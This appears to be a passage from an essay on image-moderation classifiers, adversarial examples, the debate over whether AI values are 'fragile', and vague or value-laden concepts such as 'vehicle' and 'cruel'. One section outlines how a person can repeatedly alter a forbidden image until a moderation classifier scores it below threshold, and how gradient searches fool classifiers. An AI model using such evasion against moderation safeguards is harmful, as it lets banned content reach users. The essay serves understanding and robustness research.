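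The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, which is higher when a classifier finds more of the unsafe pictures and raises fewer false alarms, up to a maximum of 1. The best overall was GPT-4V, a multimodal model that newer ones have long since replaced. It scored 0.85 for sexual pictures and 0.74 for violence, but only 0.42 for hate. It caught 86% of the hateful pictures but also flagged 43% of the safe ones in that category. These figures imply that only about 28% of the pictures it flagged as hateful were hateful according to the annotators. The 58 hateful pictures that both GPT-4V and a smaller classifier called safe included some with a swastika tattoo.

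Prompt wording also affected the results here. GPT-4V scored 0.61 overall when the prompt only asked whether a picture was safe, and 0.71 when the prompt gave the definitions and told the model to disregard its own. Part of its apparent error therefore came from defining "unsafe" differently.

Three classifiers that detect sexual content did worse on AI-generated pictures than on photographs, and often failed to flag nudity in an artistic style. To test whether the style was the cause, Qu and colleagues used an image generator to gradually turn unsafe photographs into oil paintings. The classifiers flagged the pictures as unsafe less often as the painted look grew stronger, although only 17 original photographs remained after the team discarded those whose content changed.

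Whether these were mistakes depends on the policy. Qu and colleagues judged pictures by content and intent, whatever the style, but acknowledged that it is an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe as art. Meta's current rule allows nudity in "real-world art", such as a photograph of a painting, sometimes behind a warning and an age limit. It removes digital nudity even if it doesn't look realistic. A photograph of an oil painting and an AI-generated imitation could look the same on a screen, but the rule would allow the first and remove the second. Because the rule depends on how the picture was made, detecting nudity perfectly would not be enough to apply it.

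### Giving a model the policy in words

A classifier trained under one policy needs new labels when the policy changes. A multimodal model can instead read the policy along with the picture. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich et al., 2024) trained an open model, Llava-OneVision, to do this. Its policy has nine categories, such as nudity, violence and weapons, each with a list of what a picture should not show and what it may show. The model gives a rating, a category and a reason.

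To test whether models followed the policy, the researchers took pictures that broke it and added a statement that the relevant category was now allowed. The right answer changed from "unsafe" to "safe". They combined the share of correct answers on these exceptions, PER, with ordinary balanced accuracy, Acc:

score = 2 × PER × Acc / (PER + Acc)

This score can flatter a model that ignores the policy. A model that calls everything safe gets 100% of the exceptions right and has a balanced accuracy of 50%, for a respectable-looking score of 67%. A better measure is how much more often a model calls these pictures safe after the policy changes. The published results make it possible to calculate this:

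| Model | Unsafe pictures called safe under the ordinary policy (%) | Called safe once the policy allowed them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-7B | 8.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 82.2 |
| Llava-OneVision-7B | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| ImageGuard | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 99.4 | 100.0 |

LlavaGuard and GPT-4o clearly responded to the change, while the other four hardly responded. LlavaGuard had an advantage because its training included exceptions of the same form. Switching off a whole category is also a much cruder change than allowing nipples on a cancer poster but not elsewhere.

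Helff and colleagues report that LlavaGuard was nearly as accurate on pictures close to the boundary as on clear ones. Annotators had decided which side of the boundary those pictures fell on, so the result shows that the model learned to place the boundary where they did. In a separate check, people agreed with 88% of the model's ratings and 81% of its reasons. However, they saw the model's answer before judging it, and ImageNet's workers showed how readily people accept a label they are shown.

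The team also ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet. It put about 36,000 pictures in the category for weapons and drugs, mostly because ImageNet has classes for rifles and tanks, but classified only 11,000 of them as breaking the policy. Assigning the category depends mainly on what is in a picture, while finding violations requires a standard for what counts as an acceptable picture of a rifle. An earlier classifier had flagged over 40,000 ImageNet pictures as unsafe across all categories, compared with LlavaGuard's 20,000. The researchers attributed the difference to the earlier classifier's failure to separate harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones.

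Custom policies are a standard feature of newer systems. Google's ShieldGemma 2, released in 2025, gives the probability that a picture breaks a written rule, so a developer can choose the threshold. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a small NVIDIA model that judges pictures, prompts and replies together in 12 languages and accepts a developer's own policy. The paper describes the model as broadly competitive with more specialised systems.

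*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares giving models instructions with giving them examples, using labels from the social network Bluesky. The instructions show how much a written policy can leave open. The "porn" label covers full-frontal nudity, which a model can detect, and anything "overtly sexual", which requires judgement. "Rude" covers disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose". The label "other-unsafe" is for problematic content that breaks the policy but fits no other label. A model can use it for unforeseen cases, but the definition provides almost no guidance on recognising them.

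Platforms increasingly use such models to make these decisions. In 2016, people at Facebook made nearly all removals by hand, apart from things like spam. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* announced a gradual move to AI-first enforcement in areas where the models consistently outperform its existing methods. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the policy behind the couple's removed posts, the new systems found more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta checks the models against its most experienced reviewers, so a "mistake" here is a decision that differs from Meta's reading of its own rules. People still write those rules and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

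### Underwear, bikinis and the law

Lawmakers have had to choose between the same two kinds of question for AI-made sexual images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act (2025) makes it a crime to publish certain fake intimate images of a real person without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Its definition of "intimate" is mostly a list of things to look for, including uncovered genitals, an uncovered adult female nipple and sexually explicit conduct. A fake picture of a colleague standing in her underwear would usually fall outside this definition, even if she found the picture humiliating.

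The law in England and Wales, which Parliament extended in 2025 to cover making such images as well as sharing them, goes further. It treats breasts, buttocks or genitals as exposed even when underwear covers them, and it includes acts that a reasonable person would consider sexual. But it generally excludes anything of a kind ordinarily seen in public. A bikini can cover as much skin as a bra and pants, so a court would have to distinguish them by what people ordinarily wear in public, such as at the beach.

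## What happens when a learned category is pushed to extremes

Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a moderation classifier can alter it slightly, check the new score, and repeat until the score falls below the threshold. The classifier may be very accurate on the pictures people usually post, but this person is looking for one of its mistakes. Someone can also search for the image that a classifier scores highest as "bagel" or "face". Either search can reach images that no labeller saw or imagined.

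### Recognising a face and searching for the best one

Accuracy tests measure how a classifier does on the images that turn up. A search for the highest score looks for:

x\* = the image x with the largest s(k, x)

Here s(k, x) is the score for class k, and x can be any image. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible pictures has more than 360,000 digits. ImageNet's photographs are a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of these possible pictures.

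Suppose a classifier gives real faces scores of up to 10, but one image in a million is a meaningless pattern that scores 12. Someone who looks at 1,000 random images has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one of these patterns, but a complete search for the highest score always returns one. A low average error rate therefore doesn't mean that the highest-scoring image will be a face.

Researchers use gradient ascent to search for an image that scores highly for a category. They calculate how a small change to each colour value would affect the score, adjust all the values to raise it, and repeat. This is like training a classifier, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

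### The argument about noses

The difference between recognising and searching became important in a dispute about AI and human values. In 2009 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile. He suggested that an AI that shaped the future around everything people value except avoiding boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face. But systems trained on photographs of faces don't leave out the nose. Almost none of the portraits on a website of generated faces looked blatantly wrong, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. A system that learns from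 many examples is more likely to make small errors, and Yudkowsky's examples of missing components provide little evidence about errors of that kind.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was unconvinced and asked to be woken when the "maximally-facelike image looks human". The strongest form of the objection is that a system pursuing a goal compares many plans and picks the one its learned standard scores highest, rather than a typical one. If that standard is badly wrong about any plans the system can find, the system is likely to pick one of them.

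Others answered that modern image generators don't push learned categories to extremes. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, producing images roughly as often as similar ones occur in its training data. Better training makes the faces it generates more realistic, not more extreme. An AI could perhaps choose plans similarly, by sampling realistic ones while a learned evaluator steers it towards good ones. However, sampling keeps plans close to what the system has learned to treat as realistic, so a developer who wants unusually good plans has to steer harder, which makes the result depend more on the evaluator.

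The dispute is partly about how future AI systems will choose plans, and pictures of faces can't settle that part. But Soares's test is about images, and researchers have run versions of it.

### Images with the highest class scores

In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2015), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a classifier called it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An image altered to cause such a mistake is an adversarial example. Their explanation was that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1, and the average weight has a size of 0.01. Moving every value by 4/255 in the direction that raises the score adds:

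(4/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 24 points

In the opening example, the scores for "bagel" and "dough" differed by only half a point. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but near a given image they behave enough like one for the attack to work.

Searches can also produce images that depict nothing recognizable. In "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" (2015), Anh Nguyen and colleagues made images that looked like static or abstract patterns, which an ImageNet classifier assigned to ordinary classes with over 99% confidence. In "Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?" (2019), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton report that if the search starts from a photograph, an ordinary network usually yields a grainy version of that photograph. These results support Soares's claim for ordinary classifiers.

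Adversarial training changes this. Developers choose the weights to minimise:

the average, over training images x, of the largest penalty for any x + δ, with every value in δ between −ε and ε

Here δ is a change to the image and ε is the largest change allowed to any colour value. The developers train the classifier on the worst small alteration of each photograph that they can find. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) shows that maximising such a classifier's score for a class produces images that resemble members of that class. Kaur and colleagues found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which uses a classifier's most common answer across many noisy copies of an image.

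The resulting images also depend on the range of the search. Fort and Whitaker's *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) describes a way to produce natural-looking images from CLIP without a generator. The method builds each image from layers that range from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture to 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusts all the layers at once to raise the scores of several CLIP models. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopts the method because an unrestricted search over pixels can exploit the quirks of one model, producing images that another model barely recognizes.

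These results support Grace's view more than Soares's challenge suggests, since some images made by maximising a score do look right. But the layered method works in large part because a restriction steers the search away from images on which the scores are unreliable. A search for good plans would need a similar restriction, and what counts as a natural-looking plan is much less obvious.

### The most probable image is not a typical one

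Maximising can go wrong even with a diffusion model. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are so many sequences with about 60 heads that anyone who flips the coin 100 times will get something like that, and practically nobody will see 100 heads.

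In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models towards images to which the models assign unusually high probability. The results were blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on how much noise remained when the steering began. The training data contained no cartoons, and ordinary sampling never returned these high-probability images in practice. On a dataset of faces, the probability that the model assigned to an image had a 97% correlation with a measure of how much information the image contained, with simpler images rated more probable.

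This supports the people who said generators work because they sample. It isn't quite Soares's test, because an image's probability doesn't measure how much it resembles a face. A cartoon is also a milder failure than static.

Sampling and maximising also differ by degree. Developers often guide a diffusion model with a classifier, moving the image at each step in the direction:

gradient of ln p(x) + w × gradient of ln p(c | x)

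Here p(x) is the generator's probability for the image, p(c | x) is the classifier's probability for the wanted class, and w sets how strongly the classifier influences the result. With a very large w, the process nearly maximises the classifier's score. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses an adversarially trained classifier as the guide because guidance from an ordinary one tends to produce imperceptible, meaningless changes.

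### A mistaken boundary or a missing one

Searching for extreme examples of a category can expose two different failures. The first is that the model draws a boundary in the wrong place when people have a clear one, as when a classifier labels static as a lion. More training can correct this. The second is that the search finds an image for which people have no boundary, so someone has to set one.

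*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence mainly about mistaken boundaries. The study uses four of the strongest adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on 1,000 validation photographs, before and after a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255.

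| Classifier | Unaltered photographs (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 |

An ordinary classifier's accuracy under such an attack is close to zero, so this is progress, but the best of the four still misclassifies more than a third of the photographs after changes that people would barely notice.

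The attacks stay close to existing photographs, so the team also searched for new images with BigGAN, an image generator. They gave two of the classifiers different target classes, A and B, from a list of eight that included lions and race cars, and looked for an image x that minimised:

−ln f(A | x) − ln g(B | x)

Here f and g are the two classifiers' probabilities. If one classifier gave "lion" 90% and the other gave "race car" 90%, the value would be about 0.21, and if they disagreed completely, it would be 0. Each run tried at most 11,000 candidates, which is a very small search by computing standards. The team kept 1,008 images and asked 60 people to choose between the two class names, with ten people judging each image.

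Each classifier matched participants' choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' overall average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them agreed with each participant. But the individual rates show that none of the four classifiers consistently agreed with participants.

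A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used in the search. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The 14-point gap is good evidence that the classifiers' category boundaries are mistaken, because people largely agreed on labels that the classifiers missed.

When participants disagreed about an image, we can't tell why from their votes alone, though an image partway between a lion and a golden retriever may have no right answer. Participants had to choose one of two names, so even when they agreed, they might have been choosing the better of two poor labels. Software that detects unfamiliar images might catch some of these pictures, but people can also search for images that get past the detector.

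### Bleggs and rubes

Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the company Aligned AI, uses the term "model splintering" for one way that a category's boundary can turn out to be missing. Features that had always occurred together stop doing so, and a concept based on them no longer gives a single classification. Armstrong's main example, borrowed from Yudkowsky, is a factory that sorts two kinds of object. Bleggs are blue, egg-shaped and furry, and glow in the dark, while rubes are red, cube-shaped and smooth, and don't glow.

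A system could learn many rules for "rube" from these objects. The table gives the score under four of them, with each feature counted as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| Rule for "rube" | Ordinary rube | Ordinary blegg | Furry red cube that doesn't glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ¼ red + ¼ smooth + ¼ cube + ¼ dark | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

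All four rules correctly classify all the factory's usual objects, even the last, which treats redness as evidence that an object is not a rube. No test on those objects could therefore distinguish between the rules. The workers may do no better with the furry cube, because they never had to decide whether colour or texture mattered. Reproductive medicine split "mother" into several meanings in much the same way.

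In Armstrong's proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, the system first generates the possible extensions of a concept, and then it or a person chooses among them. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a test with pictures of smiling people marked "happy" and unsmiling people marked "sad". When the system later meets a smiling person marked "sad", it should produce two candidate rules, one based on expressions and one based on text.

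Generating candidates is hard because almost any detail can serve as a feature. If every training picture shows either two zeros or two ones, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But each curve of a zero would also be enough to classify the picture. Armstrong proposes using unlabelled pictures to narrow the choice. If many of them pair a zero with a one, the two digits vary separately, while the curves within each digit still appear together.

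Some concepts have an obvious extension, since a repainted car is still a car. Others have several. The everyday idea of temperature has led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel. When the candidates conflict, a system can ask someone or look for a compromise, for example by maximising:

ln R₁ + ln R₂

R₁ and R₂ are an outcome's scores under two candidates. Scores of 9 and 1 give about 2.2, while 5 and 5 give about 3.2, so the formula favours outcomes that do reasonably well on both. Armstrong calls this kind of compromise a placeholder and accepts that it doesn't really work when the candidates reward opposite things. Armstrong also concedes that deciding whether a concept has extended "well" is a value judgement, and that the values behind that judgement have to be extended too.

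### Who could choose for "face"

In an ordinary portrait, the front of a person's head also looks like a face to viewers and gets a high score from a face detector. A search for high-scoring images can find cases where these three properties don't occur together. Nobody wants "face" to mean whatever a particular detector scores highly, so that definition is easy to reject.

Who can judge whether the highest-scoring image is a face depends on what "face" means. If it means something that looks like a face, ordinary viewers can settle the question by a large vote. If it means the front of a real person's head, the viewers can all be wrong, because a generated portrait may look perfect without showing a real person. The choice between these meanings depends on what the system is for, so whoever is responsible for its use has to make it. Whether people have the same authority over what counts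 as a good plan is a separate question.

Viewers' judgments may also be a poor guide to category membership at the extremes. Researchers searching for images that excite face-selective neurons have made artificial ones that do so about as strongly as real faces. A similar search might find a picture that strikes people as more face-like than any real face. Viewers could all agree on how it looked and still disagree about whether it was a better example of a face or just an effective caricature.

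## Whether value concepts differ from object concepts in kind or in degree

A large vote can settle whether a picture looks like a face but not whether a punishment is cruel, since majorities have approved of punishments that almost everyone now condemns. This makes "face" and "cruel" seem like different kinds of concept, but votes can't discover the answer to every question about objects either. Voters can be wrong about which animal is a black-footed ferret, and a vote on whether Waismann's gigantic animal was still a cat would only decide how to use the word "cat".

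One view is that value concepts differ from object concepts in kind. Another is that they differ only in degree, having more of the openness found in all ordinary words. A third is that the important distinction isn't between values and objects.

### What a stipulation costs

Choosing a different threshold for a crowd in ReImageNet would have harmed nobody. A prison service that had to decide whether solitary confinement becomes cruel after 15 days or after 60 would also be choosing a cutoff on a known scale, but its choice could keep a prisoner alone for another 45 days.

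Pruss (2022) makes a similar contrast, assuming robust moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what people think. Speakers could decide to use "bald" differently without losing anything, but they couldn't do the same with "moral obligation", because on this view nothing else could play the same central role in people's lives.

Redefining an ordinary descriptive word can have serious consequences too. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed counting patients as dead if their brains had permanently stopped working, even if a machine kept their hearts beating. "Dead" is a biological word that also applies to plants and insects, but the definition affects when doctors may remove a heart for transplant. The consequences of redefining a word therefore depend on what people use it for as well as on the word itself.

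A better argument for a difference in kind uses a procedure that David Chalmers recommended in "Verbal Disputes" (2011), in which both sides stop using the disputed word and see what they still disagree about. If two people disagree about whether a toy gun is a gun, they can call it "a plastic object shaped like a revolver" and have nothing left to argue about. But people who disagree about whether 30 days of solitary confinement is cruel can avoid the word "cruel" and still disagree about whether to let the prisoner out, because their dispute is about what to do.

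### Gallie's contested concepts

In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), W. B. Gallie tried to explain why people keep disputing concepts such as art, democracy and social justice. He imagined a championship that goes to the team with the best style of play, whatever the scores. Each team's supporters rank the elements of good play differently and try to persuade the others. Nobody is misusing the word "champions", and no further facts about the matches would end the argument.

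Gallie set several conditions for an essentially contested concept. People must use it to credit someone with an achievement, and the achievement must have parts that people can weigh differently. The rival groups must know that others dispute their use of the word. They must also all look back to an original example, which gives them a reason to think they are arguing about the same thing.

Another condition is that the achievement can change in ways nobody could predict. Gallie called this being "open", and it closely resembles open texture, so unforeseen cases alone don't distinguish his concepts from words like "mother". The rivalry over who deserves the praise does distinguish them. His account fits "art" well, but it fits "cruelty" and "harm" less well, because they aren't achievements and their users don't look back to an agreed example. It therefore covers only some value concepts.

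### McDowell and the outsider

"Cruel" is what philosophers call a thick concept, a term Bernard Williams popularized in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it, whereas calling it "wrong", a thin concept, does little except condemn it. It might be possible to split a thick concept into these two parts. If "cruel" means "causes suffering for pleasure, and is bad", a classifier could learn the first part and people could supply the second.

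In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell argued against the view that a purely descriptive part of the concept of cruelty determines which acts are cruel. If it did, an outsider who had no idea why anyone minded cruelty could learn that part and apply the word correctly to new acts, and McDowell saw no reason to expect this. Pulling the wings off a fly, reading out a colleague's love letter and pretending not to see a lonely child may have nothing in common that the outsider could pick out. Philosophers call this feature of value concepts shapelessness. If McDowell is right, a moderation policy that replaces "sexualised" with a list of visible features will misclassify some pictures however long the list becomes.

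One reply is that chairs are shapeless too. Nobody could write a description in terms of atoms or pixel values that picks out all chairs and nothing else, but networks learn to recognise chairs from examples. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made a related objection in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn a moral word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases much as others do. They could hardly do that if the examples had no pattern in common.

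McDowell's defenders can accept that there is a pattern and say that people find it by understanding why cruelty matters. If so, a system that had learned only the pattern in past verdicts might match people on ordinary cases but go badly wrong on an act unlike any of them, much as image classifiers do when someone searches for their mistakes. But that is a difference in how well a concept extends to new cases, and some object concepts also extend badly.

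### Whether people can be wrong

Some critics of Grace's comparison between faces and values raised another difference. Viewers can't all be wrong about whether a picture looks like a face, but a plan can look good to everyone and still be bad.

Most of this contrast between object and value concepts comes from comparing whether an animal looks like a ferret with whether a punishment is actually cruel. People are also close to being final authorities on whether a punishment looks cruel to them, and they can all be wrong about whether an animal is actually a ferret.

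One difference between object concepts and value concepts is whether people agree on who can correct their judgments. A zoologist can correct people who voted for the wrong label for a ferret, and most of them will accept the correction because they recognise her expertise. There is no similar agreement about who could correct them on cruelty. Judges, priests and moral philosophers have all claimed some authority, but people who disagree with their verdicts often don't defer to them.

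### Weeds, moral facts and borderline cases

The case for a difference in degree begins with Waismann's argument, which was about object concepts such as "cat" and "gold". Object categories also depend on people's purposes. Farm robots, for example, use cameras to find weeds, and a weed is roughly a plant that the farmer doesn't want there. A maize plant is a crop in a maize field and a weed in a soybean field. A botanist who knew everything about the plant but not what the farmer was trying to grow couldn't say which it was. "Weed" is therefore an object category that includes an evaluation, which puts it somewhere between "maize" and "cruel".

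Moral realists add that value questions have answers independent of opinion. In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), Richard Boyd treated goodness much as he later treated species. He described it as a cluster of things, such as friendship and health, that meet important human needs and tend to support one another. On this account, people can discover that they were wrong about what is good, just as they discovered that fool's gold isn't gold. The cluster also has unclear boundaries, so if Boyd is right, we should expect borderline cases in ethics as well as in zoology.

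Moral words seem to have borderline cases. In "Vague Value" (2014), Dougherty is confident that readers will agree that some ethical terms have them, whatever they think of his examples. He distinguishes this vagueness from incommensurability, the difficulty of comparing different values, such as liberty and security.

Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, gives an example that involves only one scale. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes. Let P(n) mean that he may look away for n seconds. Then three claims all seem true:

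P(1) is true.

P(300) is false.

For every n from 1 to 299, if P(n) is true, then P(n + 1) is true.

These claims can't all be true, because applying the last claim 299 times leads from P(1) to P(300). The same puzzle arises for "bald" if one removes a man's hairs one at a time. Not every moral theory allows such cases. Schoenfield mentions one that requires people to always produce the most pleasure, with no vagueness about which act does so.

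Russ Shafer-Landau argued in "Vagueness, Borderline Cases and Moral Realism" (1995) that moral realists can accept borderline cases. If he is right, disagreement between two well-informed people about Darryl's 40 seconds isn't evidence that there are no moral facts, just as disagreement about whether a man with thinning hair is bald isn't evidence that nobody is bald.

### Why nobody loses sleep over an apple

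Schoenfield thinks that moral vagueness differs from ordinary vagueness. The apple variety "Kidd's Orange Red" got its name because its colour was so hard to classify. Someone who has examined one of these apples closely may still not know whether to call it red, but they won't lie awake over it, as people do over whether an act was permissible.

The usual theories of vagueness explain why the apple attracts little interest. Semantic theories attribute vagueness to language, because speakers have never settled exactly where "red" stops. Epistemic theories attribute it to ignorance of an exact boundary, which nobody can find because it moves with tiny changes in how people use the word. On either theory, once someone knows the apple's exact colour, the only remaining question is about language.

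Schoenfield argues that neither theory works for morality if robust moral realism is true. Schoenfield's example is a community called Liberal, whose members say that looking away for 50 seconds is permissible in a case like Darryl's, where other English speakers say it isn't. One option is that "permissible" has a slightly different meaning in Liberal, so both communities are right. But then they don't really disagree, and what a father can truly call permissible depends partly on how his neighbours talk. The other option is that the word refers to the same property in both communities. Small differences in usage then don't affect what it refers to, so it is hard to see how usage could be the source of the vagueness. Schoenfield concludes that the vagueness must be in the moral facts themselves and would remain even for people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language.

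This gives a realist a reason to think that "permissible" and "red" differ in kind, even though both have borderline cases. The argument has several opponents. Wen offers a semantic account designed for a more modest moral realism. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends the epistemic theory. Schoenfield acknowledges that anyone who finds vague facts incredible can instead use her argument to reject robust realism. Switching to expressivism, on which moral statements express attitudes instead of describing facts, may not help, since *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism* argues that it can't adequately explain borderline cases either.

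The lost sleep is weaker evidence than the argument about Liberal. An importer would care a great deal about the colour of Kidd's apples if a tariff applied only to red ones, but he would stop wondering once the customs service ruled. If a court ruled that parents may look away for up to 60 seconds, Darryl could still wonder whether 50 had been too long.

### No vehicles in the park

Hart's best-known example, from 1958, is a rule that depends on an object word, "vehicle". The rule bans vehicles from a public park. It plainly covers cars, but Hart thought it uncertain whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Lon Fuller replied with the case of a working truck from the Second World War that some residents want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule should keep it out.

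Hart and Fuller both relied on intuitions they expected others to share, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* points out. Tobia's *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) tested some of those intuitions on ordinary people, law students and US judges. People largely agreed that a toy car isn't a vehicle, but all three groups split over whether a canoe is one, so legal training doesn't seem to settle the question.

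Tobia mainly wanted to test the tools that judges use to find a word's ordinary meaning. In one experiment, 206 people judged ten objects. Some said whether each object was a vehicle. Others said whether each was an "ailac", a made-up word that replaced "vehicle" in either a dictionary definition or data on how news articles use the word, so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew. Most people think an airplane is a vehicle, but most of those who had only the news data said it wasn't an ailac. Across the experiments, dictionaries and usage data led people away from the ordinary judgement at least 20% to 35% of the time.

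Tobia suggests that "vehicle" has a broad use, which includes canoes and airplanes, and a narrow one, limited to cars and similar things. A law that registers every means of transport calls for the broad use, while an insurance contract for common vehicles may call for the narrow one. As with the toy gun, the word alone doesn't show which use to choose, but the purpose of the law or contract may.

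The experiment with 206 people covered only the word "vehicle". Tanswell, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, compared judgements about the word with judgements about a rule that uses it. People saw two possible vehicles at a time and chose the better example of a vehicle, the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign, or the bigger nuisance in a park. The researchers used these choices to score each object, so an ambulance could rank above a skateboard as an example of a vehicle but below it as a violation. They found that both the wording of the sign and the intention behind it influenced judgements about violations.

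### The same dog under two questions

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found a similar effect in the kind of labels developers use to train classifiers. They wrote four simple codes, covering clothes at work or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, 20 people answered factual questions about each of 2,000 pictures or comments, and another 20 judged whether it broke the code.

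The people who answered factual questions never saw the rule. The researchers worked out a verdict from their answers:

violation = 1 if at least one of the three features is present, and 0 otherwise

The factual answers implied more violations than the other group reported, though the two groups should have agreed on average if judging a violation were just a matter of spotting the features. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothes and comments. Telling people what the labels were for, such as deciding whether a dog would suit a small indoor space, didn't remove the difference.

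Part of the gap may come from how the researchers combined the answers. Three questions give a labeller three chances to say yes by mistake. If each mistake had an independent 5% chance, about 14% of harmless pictures would count as violations (1 − 0.95³). People who were judging the rule also gave fewer yes answers for 11 of the 12 features. But they named the features as reasons for their verdicts, so anyone who had already decided that a dog was allowed had little reason to call it large. The results for individual comments are weak too. Only 3.5% of comments got significantly different verdicts, which is no more than chance could produce with a 5% significance threshold. The figure for meals was 37.8%, far more than chance would produce.

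A likely explanation for the rest is that people use a stricter standard for "large" when the answer could keep a dog out of a building. The word is purely descriptive, and the dog is the same size in both conditions. Classifiers trained on the factual labels reproduced the difference, predicting more violations than people found when they judged directly whether the rule was broken.

"Vehicle" and "large" have not necessarily become value concepts. In *Closing In on Open Texture*, Thornton (2023) argues that Hart's open texture differs from Waismann's, and that the English name hides this. Waismann's German phrase, *Porosität der Begriffe*, means "the porosity of concepts". The translation dropped "concepts", which made it easy to apply the idea to laws as well. Fuller's truck supports Thornton's distinction, because the concept "vehicle" clearly applies to it but it is still unclear whether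 the rule does. If Thornton is right, Waismann's cat alone can't show that disputes about rules or values differ only in degree from the ordinary openness of concepts.

### Drawing the line at the source of truth

The experiments give some reason to classify disputes by what would settle them, rather than by whether the word names an object or a value. Both kinds of word can raise any of the problems described so far. Whether a slap burst a child's eardrum is a hidden fact that a doctor can check. How much pain an injection has to cause before it counts as harm is a question about a vague scale. Whether a chatbot that imitates a dead woman harms her is a question that nobody had to consider until recently. The same problems arise for "vehicle" when people ask whether the memorial truck still has an engine, how small a motorised toy can be and still count as a vehicle, and whether a delivery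 drone hovering above the grass is in the park.

This approach sends each dispute to someone who can help with it. It also explains why the label "value concept" is not a reliable way to judge how hard a case is, since the eardrum is an easier case than the canoe.

Its weakness is that it leaves open what settles the evaluative part of a dispute once the facts are known. If a council decides that drones count as vehicles, a resident can call that a bad rule without thinking the council is wrong about what a vehicle is. If the council declared that noise can't harm anyone, the resident could call that false. People accept that someone has authority to stipulate the meaning of "vehicle" for the park, but they don't generally accept that anyone has that authority over "harm".

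### Four tests on five disputes

Four questions help compare the cases. Is there a fact that doesn't depend on the labellers? Would more evidence end the dispute? Would anyone lose anything if the dispute were settled by stipulation? Does each side think the other is mistaken?

| Dispute | Independent fact? | Would evidence end it? | Cost of a stipulation | Other side mistaken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
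| Is the animal in a blurry photograph a cat? | yes | yes | little | yes |
| Is a toy gun a gun? | about the object, but not about which sense to use | no | little in a dataset, a lot under a weapons law | not once they notice the two senses |
| Do two photographs show the same woman? | yes | yes, in principle | a lot, if police act on it | yes |
| Is a painted nude too sexual for a general audience? | disputed | partly | a lost audience for the painter, or an unwanted picture for viewers | often |
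| Did a father harm his toddler by posting a video of her tantrum? | yes, according to moral realists | partly | lost protection for the child, or a lost post for the father | yes |

The first two tests group the cat with the face match, as cases where a careful investigator could find the answer. The third test groups the face match with the nude and the tantrum, because a false match can lead to an arrest. This test measures the stakes, which are separate from whether the question has an answer. A "stipulation" about the cat or the face match would just be a label that might be false.

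The last test singles out the toy gun. The entry for the nude is the least certain, because it depends on how people think about taste. According to Andow (2022), earlier studies suggested that people in many cultures reject the idea that an aesthetic judgement can be correct. His own results suggest that people do think such judgements can be correct, though perhaps only relative to very specific circumstances. Two people who disagree about the painting might therefore each think the other is wrong, or each think that both are right in their own circumstances.

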